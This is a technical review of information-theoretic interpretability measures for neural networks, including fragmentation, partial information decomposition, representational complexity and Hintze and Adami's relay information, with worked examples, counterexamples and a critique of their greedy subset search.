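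The next step is to find small groups of units that have at least a fraction θ of the feature's entropy, where θ is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. Such a group is a "distinct informative set" if no smaller group inside it also reaches the threshold. The feature's fragmentation is the size of the smallest such set. At θ = 1, COPY has a fragmentation of 1, with two sets of one unit each, and XOR has a fragmentation of 2. The search starts with single units and moves to larger groups, so it can stop at the first group that reaches the threshold.

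Fragmentation depends on the choice of θ. In the digit example, one of the two independent units fires for 3s and 8s, and the other fires for odd numerals. The first carries 57% of the information about whether an image is a 3, the second carries 23%, and the pair carries all of it. The fragmentation is therefore 1 at θ = 0.5 and 2 at θ = 0.9.

Bohm and colleagues applied the method to networks that evolved to repeat a stream of random bits after delays of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps. With five outputs and eight memory nodes, the matrix has 5 rows and 255 columns. Of 250 evolutionary runs, 100 produced a perfect network, and the paper shows parts of the matrix for four of these. Two of the four have a single memory node for every output. In another, one output needs three nodes.

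The remaining network contains the pair of memory nodes, numbers 2 and 7, that predict the output with the longest delay only jointly. The wiring explains how. Node 7 stores the exclusive or of one input bit and the next. A step later, the network combines node 7 with node 2, which by then holds the second of these bits, and recovers the first:

(xₜ ⊕ xₜ₊₁) ⊕ xₜ₊₁ = xₜ.

Here ⊕ stands for exclusive or. It is a roundabout way of delaying a signal, but Bohm and colleagues found it in many of their networks.

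The matrix shows which sets of units predict a feature, but not which ones cause it. When two sets predict the same feature, one may produce it while the other only reflects it. The matrix also doubles in width with every added unit, and would have over ten million entries for the digit network and its ten class indicators. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (Kerby, White and Moon, 2024) avoids listing the subsets. It first divides the data into local clusters of similar images, then looks for hidden units that depend on each other within a cluster. This method needs no labels, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of units. However, it finds units that vary together, which may not be the smallest group that determines the class.

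### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

A fragmentation matrix lists totals for groups and does not say how a pair's total is made up. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced, splits it into four parts: redundant information R, available from either unit; unique information U₁ and U₂, available from only one of them; and synergistic information S, which requires both. The parts have to satisfy three equations:

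I(C;Y₁) = R + U₁

I(C;Y₂) = R + U₂

I(C;Y₁,Y₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The three-way information is therefore R − S. Similarly, I(C;Y₁|Y₂) = U₁ + S, so conditioning on the other units of a layer does not isolate the information unique to a group.

Three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Someone has to define one of the parts, and Williams and Beer chose redundancy. They take the surprise of each class, which they call specific information, for both units, keep the smaller value, and average over the classes:

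R = Σ p(i) min[Surprise₁(i), Surprise₂(i)].

One of their examples has three equally common classes. One unit identifies only the second class, and the other identifies only the third. Together the units carry 1.58 bits about the class. Of this, 0.58 bits is redundancy, because either unit alone narrows the choice to at most two classes. The two unique parts are one third of a bit each, and so is the synergy, which arises because only the two units together can confirm the first class.

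With more than two units, the decomposition also has mixed parts, such as information available either from Y₃ alone or from Y₁ and Y₂ together. It has 18 parts for three units, 7,579 for five, and over 7.8 million for six.

### The objection to specific information

Bohm and colleagues criticize decompositions of this kind on the grounds that specific information is not additive. Williams and Beer could answer that they only compare two units on the same class and never add surprise over successive steps. The parts of their decomposition are never negative and always sum to the right total.

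But losing additivity causes trouble. Suppose four equally common classes are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, and a layer called SPLIT has two units, with Y₁ equal to the first digit and Y₂ equal to the second. Each unit carries a different bit, so the units seem to have no redundancy. However, the surprise is 1 bit for both units in every class, so the formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. If the class is learned one digit at a time, the redundancy is zero for the first digit, because Y₂ carries no information about it, and zero again for the second. The formula compares amounts of information without checking whether the units carry information about the same thing. For the same reason, it assigns 0.46 bits of redundancy to the independent digit units for "3 or 8" and "odd".

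The objection therefore holds against this measure of redundancy. It does not refute the decomposition itself, because other definitions can complete the three equations without using specific information.

Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) define the unique information of Y₁ as the smallest value of I(C;Y₁|Y₂) among all joint distributions that keep each unit's relation to the class the same but let the relation between the units vary. Makkeh and colleagues (2021) define redundancy in terms of the possibilities that both units' states rule out. A simple rule, popular in work on language models, sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(C;Y₁) and I(C;Y₂). Under this rule, the unit with less information about the class never has any unique information, whatever it encodes.

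| Redundancy in bits | COPY | XOR | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest surprise per class | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest mutual information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimised unique information | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 1 | −0.58 | 0.42 |

Only the optimised measure gives the intuitive answer in all three cases, but it applies to only two units or groups at a time. The shared-exclusions measure works for any number of units, but a part can be negative. No definition is generally accepted, so a reported amount of synergy is hard to interpret unless the measure is named.

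### Decomposing trained networks

Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) were among the first to decompose the information in neural networks. They studied pairs of units in generative networks and found that the units' information about the target became more unique late in training.

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, criticise the restriction to pairs because it misses information that requires three or more units. They decompose the information in entire layers and summarise the result in one number, the representational complexity. The degree of each part of the information is the smallest number of units from which it can be obtained. The complexity is the average degree, weighted by the size of the parts. It is 1 if every part can be obtained from a single unit, and equals the number of units in the layer if every part requires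 all of them.

This average differs from fragmentation. If each of ten units fires for a different numeral, the complexity is 1, but the fragmentation of the label at θ = 1 is 9, because it takes nine units to identify every numeral with certainty.

The main experiment used MNIST and a network of seven layers, three of which had only five units, the most that a full decomposition could handle. Ehrlich and colleagues restricted the units to eight levels of activity during both training and analysis, so the information is finite and no rounding has to be chosen afterwards. Over 20 runs, the networks reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 95.1% on the test images. Complexity fell during training and from each of the three small layers to the next. In a larger network for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, complexity plateaued early and then fell in a similar way,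 to nearly 1.

Part of the complexity comes from the redundancy measure, which is based on shared exclusions. Two binary digits in separate units, as in SPLIT, score 1.21, although each digit is available from one unit. An XOR of two eight-level units scores 1.89 instead of 2, and with on/off units it would score only 1.42. The downward trend is more informative than the exact values, but even the trend depends on the method. A rival measure that Ehrlich and colleagues tried, which uses only Shannon information, fell early in training but not from layer to layer.

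Low complexity does not establish that a layer's units are specialised, although Ehrlich describes them as becoming specialised towards the output in *Looking deep into the Network* (2023), the University of Göttingen's press release about the study. A layer whose units all copy the class also has a complexity of 1, though none of them is specialised. Ehrlich and colleagues propose a separate measure of the average number of times a layer repeats each piece of information. They also suggest computing complexity for single classes, which would bring it closer to particular information.

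Measuring complexity in wider layers requires shortcuts. A random sample of five units can make the complexity look too low, because it misses larger combinations, or too high, because a unit outside the sample may hold the same information on its own. Merging units into blocks is safer because it bounds the true complexity between the value for the blocks and d times that value, where d is the number of units in each block. If a layer of 20 units is merged into five blocks of four, the upper bound is four times the lower one.

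### Language models

Language models have too many components for a full decomposition, so recent studies have returned to analysing pairs of components. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The models processed prompts from six categories of cognitive task. The study ranked the heads by their average synergy with other heads and separately by their average redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. Middle layers were mostly synergistic, while early and late layers were mostly redundant.

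As *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains, the method reduces each head's output to its overall size at each word or word fragment, and takes the smaller mutual information as the redundancy. A head whose output changed direction with the answer but stayed the same size would look uninformative. The method also decomposes the information that the heads' present activity carries about their later activity, not about a correct answer. The pattern across layers is therefore evidence about how heads coordinate, and does not show where information about any class is located.

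*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a different calculation and got a consistent result for the early layers. It examined groups of three heads in three models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and every group it computed was redundant. This study has no target variable either.

Other studies do relate components to a target, but with different definitions. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) defines redundancy as the smaller mutual information. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the unique information of Bertschinger and colleagues, which is found by optimisation, and *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also obtains its parts by optimisation. For a layer like SPLIT, the first definition gives 1 bit of synergy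 and the optimised one gives none, so the amounts of synergy in these studies are not comparable.

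## Relay information: what passes through a group and not through the rest

A group of hidden units can carry information about the class that never affects the network's decision. For example, a unit may match the class exactly but have no effect on the decision because all its outgoing weights are zero. Subset information and particular information would both count this unit as informative, because they compare hidden units only with the class. Hintze and Adami's measure also takes into account the decision and the other units in the layer.

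### From a channel to a relay set

Hintze and Adami treat the network as a communication channel in Shannon's sense. The label C goes in, the decision Ĉ comes out, and the throughput is I(C;Ĉ). A hidden layer divides this channel into two in series, one from the input to the hidden layer and one from there to the output. To pass on every label without error, the layer needs an entropy of at least H(C), or 3.32 bits for the ten numerals. Four on/off units would be enough in principle, since they have 16 joint states.

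For the whole layer, the three-way information I(C;Ĉ;Y) is simply the throughput. The measure only becomes informative when we divide the layer into a relay set Y_R, which is the group under test, and a remainder Y_0, which contains all the other units. Relay information is the three-way information between label, decision and relay set, given the remainder:

I_R = I(C;Ĉ;Y_R|Y_0).

Hintze and Adami write H instead of I here, but they mean shared information, not joint entropy. To calculate it, they expand the three-way information into entropies and condition each one on the remainder:

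I_R = H(C|Y_0) + H(Ĉ|Y_0) + H(Y_R|Y_0) − H(C,Ĉ|Y_0) − H(C,Y_R|Y_0) − H(Ĉ,Y_R|Y_0) + H(C,Ĉ,Y_R|Y_0).

All seven terms come from counting how often each combination of label, decision and codeword occurs.

### Why hold the remainder fixed?

Hintze and Adami start from an ideal split in which the remainder shares no information with the label and the decision, so I(C;Ĉ;Y_0) = 0. The remainder's units might have zero weights to the input, to the output, or both. In such a layer, the simpler quantity I(C;Ĉ;Y_R) would seem to be enough.

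Hintze and Adami condition on the remaining hidden units because of units they call informationally inert. An inert unit neither reads from the input nor writes to the output, but it may copy the state of a unit that does relay information. The copy contributes nothing to the network, yet it shares information with both the label and the decision. They think this is unlikely in their own network, which has a single hidden layer, but perhaps more common in recurrent networks, networks with several layers or random components, and brains.

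### Relay information about one class

For a single class i, Hintze and Adami replace the label with the class indicator Z_i. They replace the decision with a matching yes/no variable, written here as Ẑ_i, which is 1 if the network outputs class i and 0 otherwise. The particular relay information is

I_R(i) = I(Z_i;Ẑ_i;Y_R|Y_0).

If the network labels a 7 as a 1, this counts as a correct answer to the question "Is it a 3?", because the true answer and the network's answer are both no. The only mistakes that matter for I_R(3) are missed 3s and other numerals labelled as 3s.

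When the relay set is the whole layer, the remainder is empty and I_R(i) equals I(Z_i;Ẑ_i). For one of ten equally common numerals, this value is at most 0.469 bits. If the network misses 4% of the 3s and labels equally many other images "3", the value for 3 is about 0.41 bits.

### A simpler form

The expansion into seven entropies is hard to interpret, but two assumptions simplify it. Hintze and Adami's paper does not include the following steps. The definition of three-way information, with Y_0 held fixed throughout, gives

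I_R = I(C;Ĉ|Y_0) − I(C;Ĉ|Y_R,Y_0).

Together, Y_R and Y_0 make up the whole layer. The first assumption is that the analysis uses the exact state of the layer, which determines the decision. Once the decision is certain, it cannot share any further information with the label, so the last term is zero:

I_R = I(C;Ĉ|Y_0).

Relay information measures how well the decision still follows the label among images that put the remainder in the same state, averaged over all states of the remainder.

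The second assumption is that the network is always right, so that Ĉ = C. Then I_R = H(C|Y_0), the uncertainty about the class that is left after reading the remainder. Since the full layer leaves no uncertainty at all, this also equals

I_R = I(C;Y_R|Y_0) = I(C;Y) − I(C;Y_0).

Relay information is therefore the class information in the layer that the units outside the group do not carry. It equals the whole-layer information minus the subset information of those other units. For a single class, I_R(i) is likewise the particular information of the whole layer minus that of the other units.

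A group's relay information therefore depends entirely on the units outside it. For example, among all groups of five units, the group with the most relay information is the one whose removal leaves the least informative set of 15.

The exact activities of even a few units nearly identify each image, so with exact values almost every group would have a relay information of about zero. Analysts therefore have to round the activities, and then the term I(C;Ĉ|Y_R,Y_0) can be nonzero. For a network that is always right, I_R = I(C;Y) − I(C;Y_0) still holds with rounded activities.

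### Values for COPY, XOR and SPLIT

In the COPY layer, each unit equals the class. In XOR, only the two units together determine the class. In SPLIT, the class has two binary digits, and each unit holds one. Suppose the network reads each layer without error.

| Bits | COPY | XOR | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset information of Y₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relay information of Y₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole-layer information | 1 | 1 | 2 |

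The relay information of Y₁ is the uncertainty about the class that remains after reading Y₂. In COPY, Y₂ determines the class, so the relay information is zero. In XOR, Y₂ doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the class, so the relay information is the full 1 bit. In SPLIT, Y₂ leaves one of the two digits unknown.

Here the relay information of Y₁ is I(C;Y₁|Y₂), which in Williams and Beer's decomposition is the sum of unique and synergistic information, so it omits redundant information. This sum does not depend on which of the disputed definitions of redundancy is used, so SPLIT causes no difficulty. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) distinguishes sources that provide the same amount of information from sources that provide the same information, and relay information preserves this distinction.

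Relay information cannot distinguish unique from synergistic information, however, and gives Y₁ the same value in XOR as in SPLIT. The names of these examples vary between papers. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) uses COPY for what is called SPLIT here, and RDN for two identical units.

The XOR value also helps interpret later descriptions of relay information. Sardar and colleagues describe it as information that passes through the relay set and is not transmitted through the remaining units. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, describe it as information contained in the relay set and not found in the remainder. In XOR, however, neither Y₁ nor Y₂ alone has the bit. A high value therefore means that the rest of the layer cannot replace the group, but the class may not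 be readable from the group alone.

The neuroscience paper *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017) defines intersection information as the part of the stimulus information in a neural response that also informs the subject's choice, and requires that it never exceed the information the response carries about the stimulus. If the class is the stimulus, an XOR unit must score zero, since it carries no class information by itself. The same unit has 1 bit of relay information, because relay information measures the unit together with the rest of the layer.

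The values for a single class behave similarly. The units for "3 or 8" and "odd" carry 0.27 and 0.11 bits of particular information about the numeral 3, and 0.469 bits together. If the network always recognises a 3 correctly, their particular relay information is 0.469 − 0.11 = 0.36 bits and 0.469 − 0.27 = 0.20 bits. These values add up to more than 0.469 bits because each includes the 0.09 bits that only the pair provides.

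### Copied units and dedicated detectors

Hintze and Adami introduced the conditioning to deal with inert copies, but it handles them poorly. Suppose Y₁ equals the class and determines every decision, while Y₂ always matches Y₁ but has no effect on the output. Without the conditioning, both units would get 1 bit. The conditioning correctly gives the inert unit zero, but it also gives Y₁ zero because the class can already be determined from Y₂.

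No other formula based on the same frequencies could tell the relay from its copy. The label, the decision and the two units agree on every image, so swapping the names Y₁ and Y₂ would leave every count unchanged. Telling the two units apart requires inspecting the outgoing weights or disabling each unit in turn.

Redundancy can also arise when no two units are alike. A layer of ten units, each of which fires for a different numeral, is about as modular as a layer can be. The detector for 3 has the maximum particular information, 0.469 bits, but its particular relay information is zero. If the other nine units are all silent, the numeral must be a 3, so together they carry the same information about 3s as the detector does.

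| Relay set (always including the detector for 3) | Particular relay information about 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 detector | 0 bits |
| 2 detectors | 0.20 bits |
| 5 detectors | 0.36 bits |
| All 10 detectors | 0.469 bits |

Any group without the detector for 3 scores zero, because the detector is then in the remainder and is enough to determine whether the input is a 3. The detector's effect on the measure appears only in larger groups, so measuring each unit on its own would miss all ten detectors.

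### Three versions of what a removed unit costs

To rank the units, Hintze and Adami move them one at a time from the relay set to the remainder. For each unit n, they record how much relay information is lost in the move:

ΔI(n) = I_R(Y_R with n) − I_R(Y_R without n).

A unit's "importance" is the running total of these losses up to and including its own removal. Its "essentiality" is the loss from removing only that unit from the full layer. According to the paper, essentiality is zero if the unit is meaningless or redundant.

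The definition of relay information gives a different result. The remainder is empty at the start, so I_R equals H(C) for a network that is always right. Moving unit n into the remainder reduces I_R to H(C|Y_n), a loss of H(C) − H(C|Y_n) = I(C;Y_n), which is the unit's subset information. In COPY, the first move reduces I_R by the whole bit, even though the network could work with only the other unit. I_R doesn't change after the first move in XOR, where the network needs both units.

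An appendix of the paper contains a proof that removing units one by one is safe if there is no redundancy. The proof uses a different quantity, the plain information that the remaining units carry about the decision, ignoring the removed units. If the decision is always correct, this quantity is I(C;Y_R), and the loss from removing the first unit, n, is the information that n adds to all the others. This loss is 0 in COPY and 1 bit in XOR.

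This second version fits both the statement about redundant units and the paper's account of "encrypted" groups, in which removing any one unit leaves the others with no information, so the last unit seems to contribute nothing. XOR behaves this way under plain subset information, but under the definition it is COPY that does.

The two versions mirror each other. When the first unit is removed, relay information falls by that unit's subset information, and subset information falls by that unit's relay information.

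The printed pseudocode contains a third version. To test a unit, it removes the unit from the relay set but conditions on the old remainder, so the tested unit is in neither set. By the chain rule, the loss is the information the unit adds beyond what all the other units in the layer carry, including those removed earlier. The loss is therefore zero for a redundant unit, even after its duplicate has been removed.

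| Loss in bits | COPY, first unit | COPY, second unit | XOR, first unit | XOR, second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain subset information | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Printed pseudocode | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the losses for each layer add up to the 1 bit that the layer carries. In the third row, they add up to 0 bits in COPY and 2 bits in XOR, so they do not equal the total.

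The third version is probably a misprint. The line before the formula computes the new remainder, but no later line uses it. The pseudocode also selects the unit whose removal leaves the least information, which would discard the most important unit first. The paper's text instead describes keeping the set with the most information. The preprint and the journal version contain the same pseudocode.

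The difference between the first two versions is more serious, because they can select different groups. Suppose the class consists of two independent bits. Units 1 and 2 both equal the first bit, and the XOR of units 3 and 4 equals the second.

Under the definition, the first unit removed is 3 or 4, with no loss of relay information. If it is unit 3, the remaining group of units 1, 2 and 4 has the full 2 bits of relay information, but these three units alone carry only the first bit. Under plain subset information, the first unit removed is 1 or 2, and the remaining three determine the class completely. Hintze and Adami say they are looking for the smallest set of units that carries all the information from input to output. In this example, only plain subset information finds such a set.

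Later descriptions of the procedure are closer to the definition. Hintze and colleagues write that they test each unit by moving it to the remainder, then keep the set that retains the most relay information. Sardar and colleagues remove the unit with the least impact on I_R. The description of the released code, Hintzelab's *Entropy-Detecting-Information-Relays-in-Deep-Neural-Networks*, mentions only a relay decomposition computed with a greedy algorithm, which could mean any of the three versions. It is therefore unclear which version produced the published results.

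At least one of the paper's conclusions depends on which quantity Hintze and Adami calculated. In the ordinary 20-unit network, some units rank as relays but have low essentiality, and they infer from this that many units contain redundant information. The inference is sound if they calculated plain subset information. If they followed their definition, low essentiality means that a unit carries little information by itself, which would point to synergy instead.

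### When the network makes mistakes

Hintze and Adami base their search on the principle that a group cannot have more information than a larger group that contains it. This is always true for subset information. It is true for relay information if the network is always right, because moving a unit from the group to the remainder cannot increase the class information missing from the remainder. The principle can fail for relay information if the network makes mistakes.

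Let the class C be a fair bit. Unit Y₁ equals C, and unit Y₂ is a fair random bit independent of C. Suppose the output weights are wrong, so that the decision Ĉ is the exclusive or of the two units. The decision is then correct for half of the images, which is no better than guessing, so I(C;Ĉ) = 0 and the full layer has zero relay information.

If Y₂ moves to the remainder, the relay information rises to 1 bit, because the class determines the decision once Y₂ is fixed. The decision equals the class when Y₂ = 0 and is the opposite when Y₂ = 1. Y₁ alone thus has 1 bit of relay information, although the pair that contains it has none. This also violates another requirement for intersection information in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, namely that the measure never exceed the information between stimulus and choice.

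The effect also occurs in a more accurate network. If Y₂ is on for only 4% of images, the network is right 96% of the time. The relay information of the full layer is then 0.76 bits, and removing Y₂ from the relay set still raises it to 1 bit.

How large can such an increase be? The three-way information has the same value whichever variable one conditions on, so another way to write relay information is

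I_R = I(C;Y_R|Y_0) − I(C;Y_R|Ĉ,Y_0).

The first term is I(C;Y) − I(C;Y_0), which never increases when a unit is removed from the relay set. The second term is the class information that the relay set adds when the decision and the remainder are already known. It cannot exceed H(C|Ĉ), the uncertainty about the label given the decision. Removing units therefore cannot raise the relay information by more than H(C|Ĉ). Both examples reach this limit, with increases of 1 bit and 0.24 bits.

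For ten equally common numerals and 96% accuracy, the limit is about 0.37 of the label's 3.32 bits. For the numeral 3 alone, it is about 0.06 bits if 4% of the 3s are missed and there are as many false alarms. These limits also hold for rounded activities.

The second term is also the only one that involves the decision. If Y₁ equals the class but the network ignores it and decides at random, the first term credits Y₁ with 1 bit and the second subtracts it. Hintze and Adami wanted this correction when they included the decision. In an accurate network, however, the correction is never larger than H(C|Ĉ), so relay information depends almost entirely on how the units relate to the class and to each other, and contains very little information about which of them the output weights use.

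## Searching for the group that carries a class

Each of the 20 hidden units in the digit network belongs either to the relay set or to the remainder, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to split the layer. Hintze and Adami computed the particular relay information for every split with a non-empty relay set. This took about 24 hours on a desktop computer for all ten numerals. Each extra unit doubles the number of splits, so a layer of 30 units would take almost three years. Hintze and Adami therefore propose a shortcut, the shrinking subset aggregation algorithm.

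### Removing one unit at a time

The algorithm starts with all units in the relay set. It moves one unit to the remainder, computes how much information the relay set still has, and puts the unit back. After testing every unit this way, it permanently removes the one whose removal leaves the most information. It then repeats the test on the remaining 19 units, and continues until one is left. This procedure is greedy, meaning that it always takes the step that looks best at the time and never reverses it.

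The first round has 20 tests, the next 19, and so on, which adds up to N(N+1)/2 = 210 tests for N = 20. The unit whose removal loses the least information depends on the numeral, so the search runs once per numeral. The ten searches took about 30 seconds in total.

Hintze and Adami conjecture that searching a layer of 1,000 units would take no more than the 24 hours that the exhaustive search needs for 20 units. The 500,500 tests per numeral would take about 20 hours if each test took as long as it does with 20 units. But the codewords would be 50 times as long, and 60,000 images are far too few to estimate how often each codeword occurs.

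The greedy search is fast enough to make comparing many networks practical. Sardar and colleagues trained 100 networks for each rate of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, and ran the greedy search on them. At the reported speeds, this search takes 50 minutes per 100 networks, while an exhaustive search would take 100 days.

### Scoring the units

The search also gives each unit a score, based on ΔI(n), the information lost when unit n leaves the relay set. This loss alone can be misleading for the last units. In XOR, plain subset information falls by the whole bit at the first removal and by nothing at the second, although the network needs both units equally. Hintze and Adami therefore add up the losses in the order of removal, n₁, n₂ and so on:

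I_A(n_k) = ΔI(n₁) + ΔI(n₂) + … + ΔI(n_k).

They call this sum the aggregated relay information, or importance, of unit n_k. Both XOR units now score 1 bit.

The intermediate terms of the sum cancel, so I_A(n_k) is the information of the full layer minus the information of the units left after k removals. The last unit removed always gets the full layer's value, whatever it carries. In SPLIT, where each unit holds one of two independent bits, the unit removed first scores 1 bit and the other scores 2, although they are equally important. Sardar and colleagues arrange the scores in a "functional association matrix" with a row for each numeral and a column for each unit. Every row therefore contains at least one full score, even if no unit is specialised.

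Essentiality does not depend on the order of removal because it considers only one removal. Hintze and Adami define it in two ways, as the information lost by removing a unit from the full layer and as the information lost by removing it from the minimal relay set. The two definitions give different values for COPY, where both units equal the class. With plain subset information, removing either unit from the full layer loses nothing. The minimal set contains just one of them, and removing that unit loses 1 bit.

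As a control, Hintze and Adami built a second 20-unit network whose structure they knew. They trained ten small networks with two hidden units each, one network per numeral, and joined them without further training. Both scores correctly identified the pair of units for each numeral, with some noise. One unit outside the pair for the numeral 1 had high importance but no essentiality. In the ordinary network, the scores formed no such pattern. Hintze and Adami concluded that single-unit essentiality does not properly reveal how the information is organised.

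Testing pairs would help, and for 20 units it requires only 190 more evaluations. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test on simulated nervous systems. It measures how much task performance suffers when two neurons are removed together, then subtracts the damage from removing each one alone. If we use lost subset information as the damage, the result is +1 for COPY (1 − 0 − 0), −1 for XOR (1 − 1 − 1) and 0 for SPLIT (2 − 1 − 1). The test is then equivalent to computing the three-way information between the class and the two units, with all other units held fixed.

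### How close the search comes

Hintze and Adami compared the groups chosen by the greedy algorithm with the results of the exhaustive search. They report that fewer than 0.9% of groups had more information than the greedy choice, and conclude that the algorithm finds the right group "in almost all cases".

That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports. There are 184,756 groups of ten units, so 0.9% of them is more than 1,600 groups. The percentage also gives only a rank. The best group might have 0.001 bits more than the greedy one, or it might have 0.1 bits more. A difference of 0.1 bits would be large, since the maximum for a numeral is 0.469 bits.

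It is also unclear what the 0.9% is a share of. The plot's caption refers to "all subsets", while the main text refers to "the correct sets". If the percentage applies to each group size separately, the search did impressively well on small groups. There are only 20 single units, so even one better unit would be 5%, and the search must have found the best one every time. If the percentage applies to all sizes together, it is weak evidence of how well the search did on small groups. Groups of one to four units make up only 0.6% of the total, so the greedy choice could be the worst at each of these sizes without pushing the figure above 0.9%.

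Hintze and Adami attribute the misses to noisy estimates and redundant groups. Noise probably does not explain why the two searches disagree, because both score the groups from the same counts, so an error that favours a group favours it in both.

### What the proof covers

For a network that is always right, the appendix proof that greedy removal is safe without redundancy is about plain subset information. Suppose a layer has three units and unit 3 is the cheapest to remove. By the chain rule, removing units 1 and 2 together costs

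I(C;Y₁,Y₂|Y₃) = I(C;Y₂|Y₃) + I(C;Y₁|Y₂,Y₃).

The last term is the loss from removing unit 1 alone, and the term before it is never negative. Removing the pair therefore loses at least as much as removing unit 1, which loses more than removing unit 3. The same reasoning shows that removing a larger group always loses at least as much as the smallest loss from removing one of its units. The argument is correct even without the assumption about redundancy.

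However, the proof compares removing two units with removing one, while finding the best single unit in this layer requires comparing the different ways of removing two. It therefore does not establish that the search would find the most informative group of every size if the estimates were perfect, which is what Hintze and Adami expect.

As a counterexample, suppose the class consists of a fair bit A and an independent bit B, which is 1 for 11% of images and so has an entropy of 0.5 bits. Units 1 and 2 encode A as their XOR, and unit 3 equals B. The layer carries 1.5 bits about the class, none of it redundant. Removing unit 1 or unit 2 loses 1 bit, while removing unit 3 loses 0.5 bits, so the search drops unit 3 first. It then has to drop unit 1 or unit 2, and the remaining unit carries no information about the class.

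| Group size | Best group | Greedy removal | Greedy addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 2 units | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| 1 unit | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |

(The last column shows the reverse procedure, which starts with no units and adds the most useful one each time.)

The best pair is units 1 and 2, but the best single unit is unit 3. A search that only removes units produces groups nested inside each other, so it can't find both. The failure can be larger than in the table. If B were worth 0.99 bits, the search would still drop unit 3 and end with a single unit that carries no information about the class. The importance scores are also misleading here. Unit 3 gets 0.5 bits and the other two get 1.5 bits each, although only unit 3 is informative on its own.

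Relay information, as Hintze and Adami define it, gives the right answer in this layer but the wrong one in the mirror-image layer, where units 1 and 2 are both copies of A. There, the search again drops unit 3 first and ends with a unit that has zero relay information, while unit 3 has 0.5 bits.

### The best group and the smallest sufficient group

Results from statistics suggest that no shortcut could find the best group of each size in every case. Statisticians face the same kind of problem when they choose a few measurements for a classifier, though they often score a group by the error rate of the best possible classifier that uses it. Adding measurements can never raise this error rate. Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) showed in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem* that any ranking of groups consistent with this rule occurs for some set of measurements, even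 when the measurements are normally distributed. A search that skips a group may therefore miss the best one.

Finding the smallest group that loses nothing is easier. In *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, Peña and Nilsson prove that backward removal finds it if every combination of measurement values has a positive probability and a single most likely class. The first condition rules out measurements that are exact copies of each other. Under these conditions, a search isn't necessary, because the smallest group consists of exactly those measurements that raise the error rate when each is removed alone from the full set.

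They describe a similar result for groups that preserve the full class probabilities, and it corresponds directly to subset information. If every codeword has a positive probability, the smallest group with all the class information consists of the units with non-zero essentiality, meaning those whose removal from the full layer loses class information. Twenty tests are enough to find this group. The counterexample meets the condition because all eight codewords occur. All three of its units are essential, and the search correctly returns all three. It fails only at the harder task of finding the best single unit.

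The digit network doesn't meet the condition. Its 20 on/off units have over a million possible codewords, but 60,000 images can produce fewer than 6% of them. Some units may therefore be able to substitute for others, and several different groups may be sufficient.

### Ties and branching

When units can substitute for each other, the search has to choose between removals that lose the same amount of information. Hintze and Adami give the example of a ten-unit layer in which three units relay all the information, and two other units together carry the same information. Once only these five units remain, removing any one of them loses nothing. The search ends with the pair if it first removes one of the three, and with the three if it first removes one of the pair. Both groups are sufficient, and removing any unit from either would lose information, but the pair is smaller.

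Hintze and Adami suggest letting the search branch at a tie and follow every option. They did not try this because it would take much longer and they do not expect redundant groups to be prominent in many networks. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that many units in the ordinary network hold redundant information. In the worst case, every removal ties until the last unit, and branching visits all million groups.

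Exact ties are rare in real data because small estimation errors almost always make one removal appear to lose slightly less information than another, so a search that branches on ties would need a tolerance for near-ties. Branching also would not fix the counterexample, because removing unit 3 clearly loses the least information at the first step and there is no tie to branch on.

### Adding units instead

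Greedy search based on mutual information has long been used in feature selection, the choice of which inputs to give a classifier. In *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) analyse both forward and backward steps. A forward step adds the feature with the most information about the class, given those already chosen. A backward step removes the feature that adds the least information about the class to the others. With plain subset information, the backward step is the same as Hintze and Adami's. Brown and colleagues prove that each step is the best single move for the probability that an ideal model assigns to the correct labels, but they stress that the steps together may not reach the best group.

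Forward selection fails on the counterexample, although backward removal succeeds. It correctly picks unit 3 first, but then neither XOR unit adds any information on its own. Brown and colleagues recommend stopping when no feature adds information. Under that rule, the search would stop at 0.5 bits and miss the remaining 1 bit.

Forward selection is nevertheless the more common choice, because it starts with small groups, whose information is easier to estimate. *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2009) rejects backward removal because its first step would require an estimate for all features together. It suggests a compromise that mostly adds features but also considers removing one at each step.

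Even forward selection runs into trouble as the group grows, so researchers have replaced the exact gain with scores that look at no more than two features at once. Brown and colleagues show that many of these scores have the form

score(k) = I(C;Y_k) − β Σ I(Y_j;Y_k) + γ Σ I(Y_j;Y_k|C),

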